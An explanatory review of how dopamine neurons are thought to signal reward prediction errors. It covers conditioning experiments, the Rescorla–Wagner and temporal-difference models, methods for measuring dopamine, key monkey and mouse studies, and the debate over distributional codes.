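# Dopamine, reward prediction error and reinforcement learning in the brain

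## Reward learning, the dopamine system and how it is measured

Dopamine is a chemical messenger that a small group of brain cells releases onto a large number of others. Most of these cells are in the midbrain, which contains a few hundred thousand of them in humans. Their branches reach the brain areas that control movement, motivation and habit. The death of these midbrain cells causes the movement problems of Parkinson's disease. Most addictive drugs raise dopamine levels, and the standard drugs for psychosis block dopamine receptors.

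The leading theory is that dopamine neurons signal a reward prediction error (RPE), which is the reward received minus the reward expected. The error is positive when a monkey gets juice it didn't expect, zero when it gets exactly the juice it expected, and negative when expected juice fails to arrive. Psychologists had argued since the 1960s that errors of this kind drive learning, and computer scientists turned the idea into an algorithm in the 1980s. A 1997 paper on monkey recordings then showed that the firing of dopamine neurons behaved much like the algorithm's error term. In *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) rank the proposal among the most influential in neuroscience. They also think the field is probably moving toward a framework that will either greatly improve it or drop it.

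### Conditioning and Kamin's blocking experiment

Psychologists study reward learning with two basic procedures. In Pavlovian (or classical) conditioning, the experimenter presents a neutral cue, such as a tone, and then an outcome that matters to the animal, such as food or a shock, regardless of what the animal does. After enough repetitions the animal responds to the cue itself, as Ivan Pavlov's dogs did when they salivated before food reached them. In instrumental (or operant) conditioning, the outcome depends on the animal's action. Edward Thorndike watched cats escape from puzzle boxes and concluded that actions with satisfying results become more frequent, which he named the law of effect. Pearce and Bouton (2001), in *Theories of Associative Learning in Animals*, write that one practical reason so much later work used the Pavlovian procedure is that the animal determines when the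 reward comes in an instrumental task, so the experimenter has little control over when each episode of learning takes place.

In *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, Leon Kamin (1967), a psychologist at McMaster University in Canada, described an experiment that contradicted the usual assumption about how animals learn. For decades, researchers had assumed that an animal would connect a cue with an outcome if the two repeatedly occurred close together in time. In Kamin's experiment, hungry rats pressed a bar for food. Occasionally, a three-minute cue came on and ended with a brief shock to the feet. A rat that has learned to fear the cue stops pressing while it lasts, so Kamin measured fear as the ratio of presses during the cue to total presses during the cue and the three minutes before it. A ratio of .50 means the cue has no effect, and a ratio near zero means the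 rat almost completely stops pressing during the cue.

Kamin gave some rats 16 pairings of a noise with shock, followed by eight pairings of the noise and a light together with the same shock. Control rats had only the eight pairings of noise and light with shock, so both groups had experienced the light with shock equally often. When Kamin turned on the light alone, the control rats almost stopped pressing, with a median ratio of .05. The rats with earlier noise training had a ratio of .45, practically the same as the .44 of rats that had never experienced the light and shock together. Their earlier learning about the noise had blocked learning about the light.

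The rats had noticed the light, contrary to Kamin's first guess. In 153 rats, the median ratio rose from .02 on the last trial of noise alone to .15 on the first trial with the light added, before the shock on that trial could have taught them anything. Kamin then raised the shock from 1 to 4 milliamperes when he added the light, and the rats did learn about the light (.14). The stronger shock alone did not explain this, because rats that had the 4-milliampere shock from the beginning still showed blocking (.36). Kamin concluded that animals learn from an outcome only if it surprises them. He also speculated that surprise makes the animal scan back through its memory of what came before, and one of the modern rivals to the RPE account includes a similar idea.

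Robert Rescorla reached a similar conclusion by varying contingency, the degree to which the shock depended on the cue. He did this by adding extra shocks when the cue was absent. With enough of these, rats stopped fearing the cue even though the number of pairings stayed the same. According to the National Academy of Sciences' memoir *Robert Rescorla* (2024), he never argued that animals perceive contingency directly, so some simpler process had to make them sensitive to it.

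Blocking is less reliable than its fame suggests. In 2016 Maes, Boddez and colleagues reported, in *The elusive nature of the blocking effect*, fifteen experiments on rats and mice that failed to produce it reliably, including one that followed a published protocol exactly and had ample statistical power. They suspect that journals had published the successes while the failures went unpublished. Soto replied, in *Contemporary associative learning theory predicts failures to obtain blocking*, that current theories already predict failure under some conditions, notably when both cues belong to the same sense, such as two sounds. The original team acknowledged in its reply, *Failures to replicate blocking are surprising and informative*, that ten of the fifteen experiments used cues of the same sense. The other five did not, so that condition cannot explain all the failures. Blocking is therefore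 not a universal law of learning, but the argument that pairing alone is not enough for learning requires only some conditions in which animals experience the pairings and fail to learn. Both Kamin and Rescorla found such conditions.

### The Rescorla–Wagner rule

In 1972 Rescorla and Allan Wagner put surprise into an equation. Each cue has an associative strength V, roughly how strongly it predicts the outcome. After each trial the strength of every cue that was present changes by

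ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

Here λ is the greatest strength that the outcome can support (larger for a stronger shock, zero if no shock comes), and ΣV is the sum of the strengths of all the cues on that trial. The prediction error is λ − ΣV. The factors α, which reflects how noticeable the cue is, and β, which reflects the kind of outcome, both lie between 0 and 1. Their product acts as a learning rate, the fraction of the error by which a cue's strength changes. Pearce and Bouton identify the sum as the rule's most important feature. Earlier theories compared the outcome with the strength of each cue separately, so a light would keep gaining strength regardless of what a noise presented with it predicted.

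If λ is 1 and the learning rate is 0.3, the error on the first noise trial is 1 and the noise gains 0.3 in strength. On the second trial, the error is 0.7 and the gain is 0.21. After 16 trials, the noise has a strength of 0.997. The light is then added with a strength of zero. Together the two cues predict 0.997, so the error is 0.003 and the light gains about 0.001. After eight such trials, its strength is still only 0.002. In the control rats, both cues start at zero, so the error on the first trial is 1, and after eight trials the noise and the light have each reached about 0.5.

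The same arithmetic covers variations that Kamin tried. After only four noise trials, the noise has reached 0.76 and the light can still gain 0.12, a partial block. *"Attention-like" Processes in Classical Conditioning* reports a ratio of .26 for rats given this treatment, between .05 for the control rats and .45 for a complete block. Tripling the number of trials with both cues, from eight to 24, left the ratio at .45, as the rule predicts if no error remains to drive learning. Doubling λ when the light appears, which crudely represents the stronger shock, restores an error of about 1, so the light gains strength. The rule predicts strengths rather than bar presses, so the fair test is the order of the groups, which it predicts correctly.

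Rescorla's extra shocks fit this account too. The animal receives them in a particular box, which is itself a cue. Shocks without the tone give the box associative strength, and the box then blocks learning about the tone.

The rule also led to the discovery of an effect that few people would have guessed without it. If a light and a sound have each separately come to predict a food pellet fully, each has a strength near 1, so together they predict about 2. When only one pellet arrives, the error is about −1, and both cues should lose strength even though food has followed them every time. *Contemporary Study of Pavlovian Conditioning* (Rescorla, 2003) describes an experiment in Rescorla's laboratory that found this loss. Rats that had received the light and sound together with the usual single pellet later responded much less to the sound.

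Blocking has a rival explanation, however, which matters for later arguments about dopamine and attention. Nicholas Mackintosh proposed in 1975 that animals stop paying attention to cues that predict no better than the cues around them. On this view, each cue has its own error, and blocking occurs because the learning rate for the redundant light falls. This fits Kamin's finding that his pretrained rats learned slightly about the light, but only on the first trial on which it appeared, as if they had attended to it once and then stopped. Pearce and Bouton judge that there is evidence for both mechanisms and that blocking probably has more than one cause. Rescorla himself called his rule demonstrably wrong in many ways. For instance, it gives two cues on the same trial the same error, but he had data suggesting that their strengths do not always change equally.

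The rule's most important limitation for explaining dopamine is that it does not account for when food arrives within a trial, because it updates only once, at the end of each trial. It also cannot explain second-order conditioning, in which a light that predicts only a tone comes to elicit a response because the tone predicts food.

### Temporal-difference learning

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto closed that gap in the 1980s with temporal-difference (TD) learning, an algorithm that updates its predictions from moment to moment. Their book *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the field's standard textbook, covers it in detail.

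A state, written s, is the situation in which the learner takes itself to be, including how much time has passed since a cue. "Two seconds after the tone" is one state and "three seconds after the tone" another. The value V of a state is the total future reward that the learner can expect from it, with later rewards counting for less:

V(sₜ) = expected value of [rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …]

where rₜ is the reward at time t. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away is worth about a third of the same reward now.

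A learner cannot wait for the whole future before it corrects a prediction. TD learning avoids the wait by noticing that if the values are right, the value of this moment must equal the reward now plus the discounted value of the next moment. Any mismatch is an error:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

In words, the TD error is the reward now, plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the present state. The learner then moves the old value a little way towards the better estimate, with α now standing for the learning rate:

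V(sₜ) ← V(sₜ) + αδₜ

In a simple example, a trial has three states (cue, wait and juice), with a reward of 1 in the juice state. The learning rate is 0.5 and the discount factor is 0.9. On the first trial, every state starts with a value of zero, so the only error is 1, at the juice, and the value of the juice state rises to 0.5. On the second trial, an error of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 also appears one step earlier, when the animal passes from waiting to juice, because the juice state now has value. On the third trial, the cue begins to gain value. After many trials, the values settle at 0.81 for the cue, 0.9 for the wait and 1 for the juice, and every error within the trial is zero.

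If the cue comes at unpredictable times, one positive error remains. The moment before the cue has almost no value, so the cue's arrival produces an error of 0.9 × 0.81, or about 0.73. If the juice then fails to arrive, the error at that moment is 0 − 1 = −1. So the positive error moves from the reward to the earliest cue that predicts it, and a missing reward produces a negative error at the time the reward was due. Researchers looked for this pattern in dopamine neurons. Second-order conditioning also follows from the equation, because arriving at a valuable cue has the same effect as a reward.

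Passing value back one step per trial is slow when the cue and reward are far apart. An eligibility trace speeds this up by leaving a temporary mark on each state the animal visits. The mark fades with every step, and an error changes the value of each marked state in proportion to the strength of its remaining mark. If the mark keeps 72 per cent of its strength at each step, a cue two steps before the juice receives about half the update that the juice state does on the first trial. The brain needs a similar mechanism because dopamine can change a connection between neurons that helped to represent the cue only if that connection is still open to change when the dopamine arrives.

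The prediction error in these equations can also train actions. If things go better than expected after an animal presses a lever, the animal becomes more likely to press it in that state. By 1992, a program trained with TD methods was playing strong backgammon.

### Stored values and models of the world

In its basic form, TD learning is model-free, meaning that the learner stores how good each state or action has been but not why. A model-based learner learns what leads to what and computes values from that knowledge when it needs them.

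A standard test distinguishes model-free from model-based learning. A rat learns to press a lever for sugar, and then, away from the lever, the experimenter makes it ill after it eats sugar. A purely model-free rat will keep pressing, because the lever's stored value changes only when the rat presses again and finds the result disgusting. A model-based rat combines its knowledge that the lever gives sugar with its new aversion to sugar, and holds back the first time it has access to the lever again. Computing from a model takes more time and effort than using a stored value, but it adapts to changes immediately instead of gradually.

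Psychologists had evidence that animals learn something like a model long before the terms "model-based" and "model-free" existed. Dudhabhate and Costa point to work by Edward Tolman and others in which animals learned from free exploration or neutral cues, without reward, and used the knowledge later. This kind of learning is hard to explain with a teaching signal that carries only reward errors. Animals also seem to mix model-based and model-free learning, so the distinction is less clear in practice than in theory.

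### The dopamine neurons and the striatum

Most dopamine neurons lie in two neighbouring regions of the midbrain, the ventral tegmental area (VTA) and the substantia nigra pars compacta (SNc). Their main target is the striatum, the large input region of the basal ganglia. The basal ganglia are a set of structures deep in the forebrain that help to select and invigorate actions. The VTA chiefly supplies the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, and also sends fibres to the frontal cortex and the amygdala. The SNc chiefly supplies the dorsal striatum. In rodents, the inner (dorsomedial) part of the dorsal striatum is more involved in flexible, goal-directed action, and the outer (dorsolateral) part in habit. Dopamine neurons at the outer edge of the substantia nigra supply the rearmost part of the striatum, called the tail. The borders between these territories are gradual.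 A single dopamine axon can branch into many thousands of release sites, which is one reason people first thought of dopamine as a broadcast signal that sends the same value everywhere.

Striatal neurons receive information about the animal's surroundings and actions from the cortex and thalamus. The great majority of striatal neurons send their output along one of two pathways. D1 neurons, which carry the D1 dopamine receptor, begin the direct pathway, and D2 neurons begin the indirect pathway. In the textbook picture, activity in the direct pathway promotes an action, activity in the indirect pathway restrains it, and dopamine adjusts the strength of the inputs to both.

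Dopamine neurons fire a few spikes a second even when nothing is happening. Researchers distinguish phasic dopamine, brief bursts and dips lasting under about a second, from tonic dopamine, the slowly changing background level. Schultz (2019), in *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity*, puts the typical reward response at one or two hundred milliseconds. Because the resting rate is low, firing can rise much further than it can fall. A neuron that fires five times a second can multiply its rate during a burst, but falling silent for a fifth of a second removes only one spike. Dips are therefore much harder to measure than bursts, and a good test of negative errors needs many trials or many cells.

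### What each instrument records and what it misses

No single method shows which neurons fire and how much dopamine they release, where and when. As a result, many disputes about dopamine are partly about how to measure it.

The classic recordings used a fine metal electrode, placed close to one neuron, to detect every spike and time it to within a fraction of a millisecond. Schultz argues that the response to a cue begins with an unselective burst, triggered by any event, and only then reflects the cue's value. A method needs a resolution of around ten milliseconds to separate these two parts, and slower methods blend them.

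An electrode does not reveal what type of neuron it is recording, so researchers working with monkeys recognised dopamine neurons by their slow, irregular firing and unusually broad spikes, often two milliseconds or longer. Some also checked that a drug acting on the cell's own dopamine receptors silenced it. The firing pattern and spike shape identify dopamine neurons tolerably well in the SNc but less well in the VTA, where some dopamine neurons lack these features and some neurons that release other transmitters share them. Discarding cells with unusual waveforms may also exclude dopamine neurons with unusual responses, which would make the population look more uniform than it is.

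Optotagging lets researchers identify dopamine neurons in recordings with little guesswork. They use genetic tools to make only a mouse's dopamine neurons produce a light-sensitive channel, then flash light through an optical fibre beside the electrode. A neuron that reliably fires within a few milliseconds of the flash is almost certainly a dopamine neuron. The method often identifies only a handful of cells per animal, and it does not show where a cell's axon ends unless researchers restrict the channel to cells with a known target. Spikes recorded at the cell body also do not show how much dopamine is released at the far end of the axon, because other chemicals there can alter release.

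Microdialysis is the older technique for measuring dopamine itself. Researchers place a probe with a porous membrane in the tissue, dopamine diffuses into fluid flowing through the probe, and they analyse the fluid. The method identifies dopamine with near certainty and can estimate its concentration, which makes it the natural choice for measuring tonic levels. But each sample usually takes minutes to collect, so a burst lasting a fifth of a second is lost in the average. The probe, a few tenths of a millimetre wide, also damages the tissue it samples.

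Fast-scan cyclic voltammetry is far quicker. The experimenter sweeps the voltage up and down on a carbon fibre thinner than a hair, typically ten times a second. Dopamine gives up electrons at a characteristic voltage, producing a current whose size depends on how much dopamine is present. The fibre also produces a large background current that drifts within a minute or two, and researchers have to subtract it. The method therefore measures the change in dopamine since a chosen moment, not its absolute level. Noradrenaline, a close chemical relative, gives nearly the same signal, so the technique is most reliable in places such as most of the striatum, where there is far more dopamine than noradrenaline.

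Since 2018 many laboratories have switched to photometry with genetically encoded sensors, above all the dLight and GRAB families. Each sensor is a dopamine receptor joined to a fluorescent protein. When dopamine binds, the receptor changes shape and the protein glows more brightly, and an implanted fibre collects the light. One mouse can carry the fibre for weeks while it runs about, so an experimenter can follow dopamine from the first trial of learning to the last. (The same fibre can instead read a calcium sensor inside dopamine neurons, which tracks their activity and not their release.)

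The weakness of photometry is that it measures dopamine only on a relative scale. Researchers report the change in fluorescence from a baseline, and the size of that change depends on how much sensor the cells have made and where the fibre tip lies. A 5 per cent rise in one mouse does not necessarily mean more dopamine than a 3 per cent rise in another. Many groups rescale each animal's recording by its own variability, which makes averaging easier but can erase real differences between animals or brain regions. The baseline is also uncertain because sensors fade under illumination. A slow fade looks much like a slow fall in dopamine, so correcting for fading may also remove a real fall. Sensors also release dopamine with a lag, which makes brief events look longer, and they respond weakly near the bottom and top of their range. Because of these limits, a photometry trace that shows no dip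 is weak evidence that dopamine did not fall.

No recording method can show by itself whether dopamine activity causes learning. Optogenetic experiments test this by switching chosen neurons on or off with light, for example when a reward arrives, and then measuring what the animal has learned. The stimulation is not fully realistic, because light drives many neurons in unison, sometimes harder than any natural event would, and overrides any differences between them. Some dopamine neurons also release glutamate, another transmitter, when they fire. These experiments therefore show what an artificial burst of activity can do, which may be more than a natural burst does.

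In healthy people, most of the evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures blood oxygen. The signal peaks about five seconds after the neural activity that causes it and averages over cubes of tissue two or three millimetres wide. fMRI does not detect dopamine, so a striatal signal that follows prediction errors may reflect dopamine arriving there, inputs from the cortex, or the striatum's own processing. The VTA is difficult to image directly because it is very small and close to pulsing blood vessels. Experiments with drugs that raise or block dopamine help to link the fMRI signal to dopamine.

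These tools also changed which animals researchers studied and what the animals did. The early recordings came from one cell body at a time, in monkeys that sat still and worked for drops of juice on a task they knew thoroughly. Genetic methods took hold first in mice. They brought experiments in which animals run, forage and navigate virtual mazes, and measurements of dopamine release at one chosen spot in the striatum. In The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine's link to reward*, the addiction researcher Erin Calipari says that the original data are sound but better tools have changed their interpretation. The neuroscientist Joshua Dudman adds, in the same article, that most tests of the RPE account have used animals near the end of training, where the signal is most robust. Dudhabhate and Costa argue that the task also matters, because dopamine mostly conforms to a simple TD model when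 such a model can solve the task, and discrepancies appear when behaviour goes beyond it.

When dopamine release in a mouse's nucleus accumbens does not match the firing of a monkey's midbrain neurons, the cause is hard to identify. The studies differ in species and usually also in the task, the amount of training and what was measured. Any of these differences could explain the mismatch.

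## The case that dopamine signals reward prediction error

In the classic account, the firing of dopamine neurons tracks the TD error rather than the reward itself. The TD equation therefore predicts the sign, size and timing of the response on every trial, including an animal's first drop of juice and the first time expected juice doesn't arrive.

### A worked example

A cue comes on, a delay follows, and at the end of the delay the animal gets a reward of 1. The learning rate is 0.5. The discount factor is 1, so waiting costs nothing. The cue comes at unpredictable times, so the moment before it keeps a value of 0 throughout. The learner stores one value for the cue and one for the delay, and both start at 0. Each trial then has three errors:

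- when the cue appears, the value of the cue minus 0;
- when the delay begins, the value of the delay minus the value of the cue;
- when the reward is due, the reward received minus the value of the delay.

The error at the start of the delay corrects the value of the cue, and the error at the reward corrects the value of the delay. Each correction is half the error. The delay is therefore worth 0.5 after the first trial, and the cue is worth 0.25 after the second. As a result, on the third trial an error occurs as soon as the cue appears.

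| Trial | Cue appears | Delay begins | Reward due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| After many trials | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward left out after many trials | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The errors within each rewarded trial add up to 1, because the stored values cancel in the sum. Learning therefore moves the error from the reward to the cue without changing the total.

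### Recordings from monkeys

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, compared this model with recordings of single dopamine neurons. In one task, a monkey learned to touch a lever for juice when a small light came on. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a burst just after the juice. After several days the burst came at the light, and the juice no longer changed their firing. When the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, firing fell below its resting rate at the moment the juice would have come. This drop came more than a second after the light, with no cue in between to mark the time.

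Across these experiments, 55 to 80 per cent of the dopamine neurons responded this way. Apple and juice produced the same kind of burst, which suggests that the burst signals how good an event is rather than what it is. Puffs of air to the hand and drops of salt water in the mouth did not produce the burst.

Schultz's laboratory also gave trained monkeys juice half a second earlier or later than usual. When the juice came late, the neurons' firing dipped at the usual time, then rose in a burst when the juice arrived. When it came early, the neurons fired a burst on its arrival, but their firing did not dip at the usual time. The simplest version of the model incorrectly produces a negative error at that time, because early juice does not cancel the stored prediction. The neurons behaved as if the early juice had ended the trial. A modeller can reproduce this by adding the assumption that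 the juice moves the learner into a new state.

These tasks had only one reward per trial, so they barely tested the idea that value is the sum of all future rewards. *Updating dopamine reward signals* describes a monkey task with several steps, in which the chance of reward rose towards the end. The discounted sum of future rewards was therefore highest in the middle of the sequence. The dopamine responses closely matched the TD errors calculated from that sum.

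### How well the numbers fit

A dopamine burst that shrinks as a reward becomes familiar would fit many theories. In *Midbrain Dopamine Neurons Encode a Quantitative Reward Prediction Error Signal*, Bayer and Glimcher (2005) looked for the exact calculation behind the burst. Two monkeys had to work out when to move their eyes to a target during a four-second trial. They earned water only if they moved their eyes within a certain stretch of the trial, and the amount rose from 0.2 to 0.28 millilitres towards the end of that stretch. The rewarded stretch moved without warning about every 100 trials, so the monkeys kept getting more or less water than before.

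Bayer and Glimcher analysed 50 neurons. They used regression to find the combination of the current reward and the ten before it that best predicted each neuron's firing just after the outcome. This let the data determine the weights. If a learner updates its expectation by a fixed fraction of each error, the expectation is an average of past rewards in which recent ones count most. With a learning rate of 0.7, the error is

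current reward − 0.7 × last reward − 0.21 × the one before − 0.063 × the one before that, and so on.

The recordings had this form, in that the current reward had a large positive weight and earlier rewards had negative weights that faded over six or seven trials. The best-fitting learning rate was indeed 0.7. Reward history significantly affected firing in 44 of the 50 neurons, but on average it explained only 29 per cent of the variation.

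The fit failed for large negative errors, which all produced no spikes. The neurons fired 5.3 times a second at rest, and Bayer and Glimcher counted spikes over only 150 milliseconds, so the count could barely fall. They suggested that another system, perhaps serotonin, might carry negative errors. They also noted that most of their negative errors came from trials with no reward, and that the spacing of spikes might carry information that their count missed.

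Other experiments do find graded dips. Naoshige Uchida, a neuroscientist at Harvard, points out in The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?* that leaving out a reward that had a 90 per cent chance of arriving causes a larger dip than leaving out one that had a 10 per cent chance. Dopamine therefore does seem to carry negative errors, but on a more compressed scale than positive ones. Niv, Duff and Dayan (2005) showed in *Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning* that, because of this asymmetry, positive and negative errors do not cancel across trials when rewards are uncertain, so the average can show a pattern that is not present in any single trial.

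The monkeys' choices are another reason for caution, because the size of the dopamine error did not predict how the monkeys changed their timing on the next trial. They apparently did not use the error for this decision. But artificial bursts of dopamine activity can drive learning. Dudhabhate and Costa cite an experiment in which stimulating dopamine neurons made rats learn about a cue when blocking would otherwise have prevented it.

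### Subtraction in single neurons

The equation subtracts the expected reward from the reward received, but a brain could also compare them by division, which is probably the more common operation in neurons. Suppose three sizes of unexpected reward raise a neuron's firing rate by 4, 8 and 12 spikes a second. If expectation subtracts 3 from each response, they become 1, 5 and 9. If it halves each response, they become 2, 4 and 6, so the largest response falls the most.

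Eshel, Bukwich and colleagues (2015), in *Arithmetic and local circuitry underlying dopamine prediction errors*, tested how expectation changes dopamine neurons' responses to reward in five mice, using light to identify the neurons. The mice received one of seven amounts of water, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres. On about half the trials, the water came without warning. On most of the others, an odour first signalled when water would arrive but not how much. The odour lowered the neurons' response by about the same amount for every size of reward. Subtraction described the effect better than division in 35 of 40 neurons.

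The neurons' response levelled off for large drops instead of rising in proportion to volume. The "reward" in the equation must therefore be something like the water's worth to the mouse, not its quantity. If so, the result is hard to explain as a general damping of responses to familiar events, because that would have reduced larger responses more.

### The backward shift

In the table, the error moves back through the delay before it reaches the cue. For years nobody saw this in dopamine recordings. The burst at the reward shrank and the burst at the cue grew, with no visible burst during the delay.

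In *A gradual backward shift of dopamine responses during associative learning* (2020), Amo, Yamanaka and colleagues looked for this shift in seven mice new to this kind of task. An odour lasted one second, and water followed two seconds later. A fluorescent sensor in the ventral striatum tracked dopamine from the first day of training. Early on, dopamine rose late in the delay, shortly before the water. The peak then moved back towards the odour in every mouse, by about 4 milliseconds a trial on average, or about one second every 250 trials. It moved faster when trained mice learned that an odour that had predicted nothing now predicted water. The final version, *A gradual temporal shift of dopamine responses* (2022), reports the shift in the activity of dopamine cells as well as in dopamine release.

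The researchers think earlier studies missed the shift partly because the moving error is small at any one moment. A slow sensor adds up these small signals, which makes them easier to see. The researchers simulated the sensor's effect to check whether it could create the shift. Slowing the signal enlarged a moving error but did not produce one in a model that had none. The mice's licking did not shift in the same way, which makes movement an unlikely explanation.

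The shift is good evidence for TD learning, but its absence would have been weak evidence against it. Suppose the learner in the example keeps an eligibility trace that does not fade. The error on the first trial then raises both stored values to 0.5. On the second trial the errors are 0.5 at the cue, 0 at the start of the delay and 0.5 at the reward, so the error jumps straight to the cue. Experienced animals may learn this way.

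Other mouse recordings fit less well. In *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling in ventral and posterior striatum*, the response to a predicted reward fell within a single session, but the response to the cue took weeks to develop. Some lag is expected, since in a simulation by Schultz and colleagues with a long delay, the model learned the timing of the reward well before the response reached the first cue. But if the error took weeks to move from the reward to the cue, it should have been visible somewhere between them for most of that time. The recordings may have missed a slow shift, or separate processes may produce the two responses.

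### The response to reward that remains

After training, the error at the reward should be zero, but some response often persists. In the mice that Amo and colleagues studied, the response to water shrank but in most cases did not disappear. They attribute this to the delay between cue and water, since an animal that cannot time the water exactly will still be slightly surprised when it comes. Evidence from monkeys supports this idea. In *The temporal precision of reward prediction in dopamine neurons*, Fiorillo, Newsome and Schultz (2008) found that the dopamine error became less precise about time as the gap between cue and reward grew.

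Luke Coddington and Joshua Dudman, of the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, think the remaining response reflects a different function, which in their model is to set how fast the animal learns. As The Transmitter explains, the signal should then shrink as behaviour nears a good solution, without necessarily disappearing. Mah, Golden and Constantinople (2024), in *Dopamine transients encode reward prediction errors independent of learning rates*, studied rats whose learning rate changed with how uncertain their surroundings were. Dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens core did not differ with the learning rate, but it varied with uncertainty about when reward would come. Both findings favour the prediction-error account, at least in that part of the striatum and in that task.

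### A clock for every cue

The model must track the time since a cue to predict that dopamine activity will dip at the moment an omitted reward was due. Schultz and colleagues built this in by splitting each cue into a series of signals, one for each moment after it appears, and giving each signal its own adjustable weight. If a moment lasts a tenth of a second, a cue that predicts reward ten seconds later needs 100 weights. The researchers acknowledged that almost nothing was known about how the brain represents a cue over time.

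Vijay Namboodiri, a neuroscientist at the University of California, San Francisco, considers this arrangement impossible for a real animal. Before learning, an animal does not know which sights and sounds will predict reward, so it would have to start a clock after every one and keep all the clocks running. In his own theory, the animal avoids this by looking back for causes only after something meaningful has happened.

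Part of the difficulty applies to any theory, because dips occur at the right time and some part of the brain must therefore track the time since the cue. This tracking seems to be rough, since Fiorillo and colleagues found that precision falls over longer delays. A few broad, overlapping signals might therefore replace 100 exact ones. Amo and colleagues add that trained animals may stop distinguishing moments in the delay that make no difference to what they should do. These replies greatly simplify the clock the brain would need, but they do not explain how an untrained animal chooses which events to time.

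### Whether the theory can fail

Namboodiri argues more broadly that the theory can fit almost any result. TD learning specifies how to calculate an error from states but does not specify the states. In The Transmitter's *Dopamine and the need for alternative theories*, he argues that this gives modellers an unlimited number of ways to adjust a model after they have seen the data. For example, when juice arrives early, modellers can remove the unwanted dip by adding a new state at the moment of reward. They can also obtain or avoid the backward shift by changing the eligibility trace. Namboodiri objects that researchers credit one version's success to the whole family but count a failure only against the version that failed. To his knowledge, no single version captures all the results credited to the theory.

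Uchida replies that TD learning is a broad class of models and that a fair test should target the features they share. In these models, the error tracks moment-to-moment changes in value, which his group tested by suddenly moving mice nearer to a reward in virtual reality. The models also predict a larger dip in dopamine when the omission of a reward is more surprising. Joe Paton, a neuroscientist at the Champalimaud Foundation in Lisbon, told The Transmitter that Namboodiri's experiments may refute one version of the model but are far from refuting the whole class. Namboodiri called that a fair point, but said that animals cannot be using a different algorithm in each paper.

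Both sides are partly right, because they are arguing about different claims. The shared predictions could have failed, but most have held. Dudhabhate and Costa call the basic finding probably one of the most replicated in neuroscience, and they find it clearest in the neurons that run from the VTA to the nucleus accumbens. Evidence about wiring may also limit the modeller's choices. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (Campbell, Ra and colleagues, 2025) describes a mouse circuit that appears to calculate the difference in value directly. But a claim that an animal uses a particular set of states needs its own evidence. The most convincing evidence would be a model whose states researchers fix on one task and use unchanged on the next.

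Samuel Gershman, a psychologist at Harvard, says he would drop the theory "on a dime" if the evidence were compelling enough, but that so far it is not. *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond* (Gershman, Assad and colleagues, 2024), a review that Uchida co-wrote, concedes that the theory's original form is probably too simple. It argues that a suitably generalised prediction error can handle three problems: dopamine rises gradually as animals approach a reward, responds to sensations and movements, and influences which action an animal chooses. It also accepts that several other findings seem to need a fundamentally different explanation.

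## Dopamine neurons that carry different errors

In the classic account, every dopamine neuron carries roughly the same error, and differences between neurons are noise. Several groups now argue that many of these differences are part of the signal, because different neurons carry errors for different predictions. In their view, some predictions are more optimistic than others, some reach further into the future, some cover only one feature of the situation, and some concern the animal's own movements instead of reward.

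### Learning a distribution instead of an average

Standard TD learning changes a prediction by the same fraction of every error, so the prediction settles at the average reward. Distributional reinforcement learning, which AI researchers developed in the 2010s, uses many predictions at once, each with one learning rate for positive errors and another for negative errors.

Suppose that a cue leads to a reward of 0 or 10 with equal chance, and that one prediction, V, has a learning rate of 0.3 for positive errors and 0.1 for negative ones. A reward of 10 raises V by 0.3 × (10 − V), and a reward of 0 lowers it by 0.1 × V. V stops drifting when the two changes are equal:

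0.3 × (10 − V) = 0.1 × V

V settles at 7.5, where each win adds 0.75 and each loss removes 0.75. If the learning rates are swapped, it settles at 2.5. Statisticians call these settling points expectiles.

| Weight of positive to negative errors | Reward is always 5 | Reward is 0 or 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 1 to 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 to 3 | 5 | 2.5 |

The average reward is 5 in both columns, so a standard learner would treat the two cues alike. In a distributional learner, the spread of the predictions shows that the second cue is risky. A learner with enough predictions can reconstruct the probability of every possible reward. *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles* (Bellini, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2026) connects this kind of learning to an economic theory in which people give extra weight to outcomes that fall short of their expectations. A learner with a 1-to-3 weighting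 would value the gamble at 2.5, and the theory predicts the same value for someone who weights disappointment three times as heavily as elation.

If dopamine neurons work this way, a single reward should excite some of them and inhibit others. After the risky cue, a reward of 5 would be 2.5 more than the pessimistic prediction and 2.5 less than the optimistic one.

### Optimistic and pessimistic neurons

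Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, looked for this pattern in existing recordings from Uchida's laboratory. The recordings came from the experiment in which Eshel and colleagues gave mice seven different amounts of water at random. For each neuron, Dabney's group estimated the reversal point, the amount at which the response changed from a fall in firing to a rise. They left out the first 200 milliseconds after the reward, when every amount caused a burst.

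Some neurons reversed between the two smallest amounts and others between the two largest, whereas the classic theory predicts nearly the same reversal point for every neuron. A reward of 5 microlitres significantly raised firing in 13 of 40 neurons and lowered it in 10. Reversal points from half of the trials predicted those from the other half, with a correlation of 0.58, so random noise cannot explain the spread. Differences between mice cannot fully explain it either, because the mouse with the most recorded neurons had six that fired more and five that fired less.

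In another task, odours signalled a 10, 50 or 90 per cent chance of water. Of 31 neurons, ten responded more strongly to the 50 per cent odour than they would for a neutral prediction, and nine responded more weakly. Chance alone would produce about three such neurons in total.

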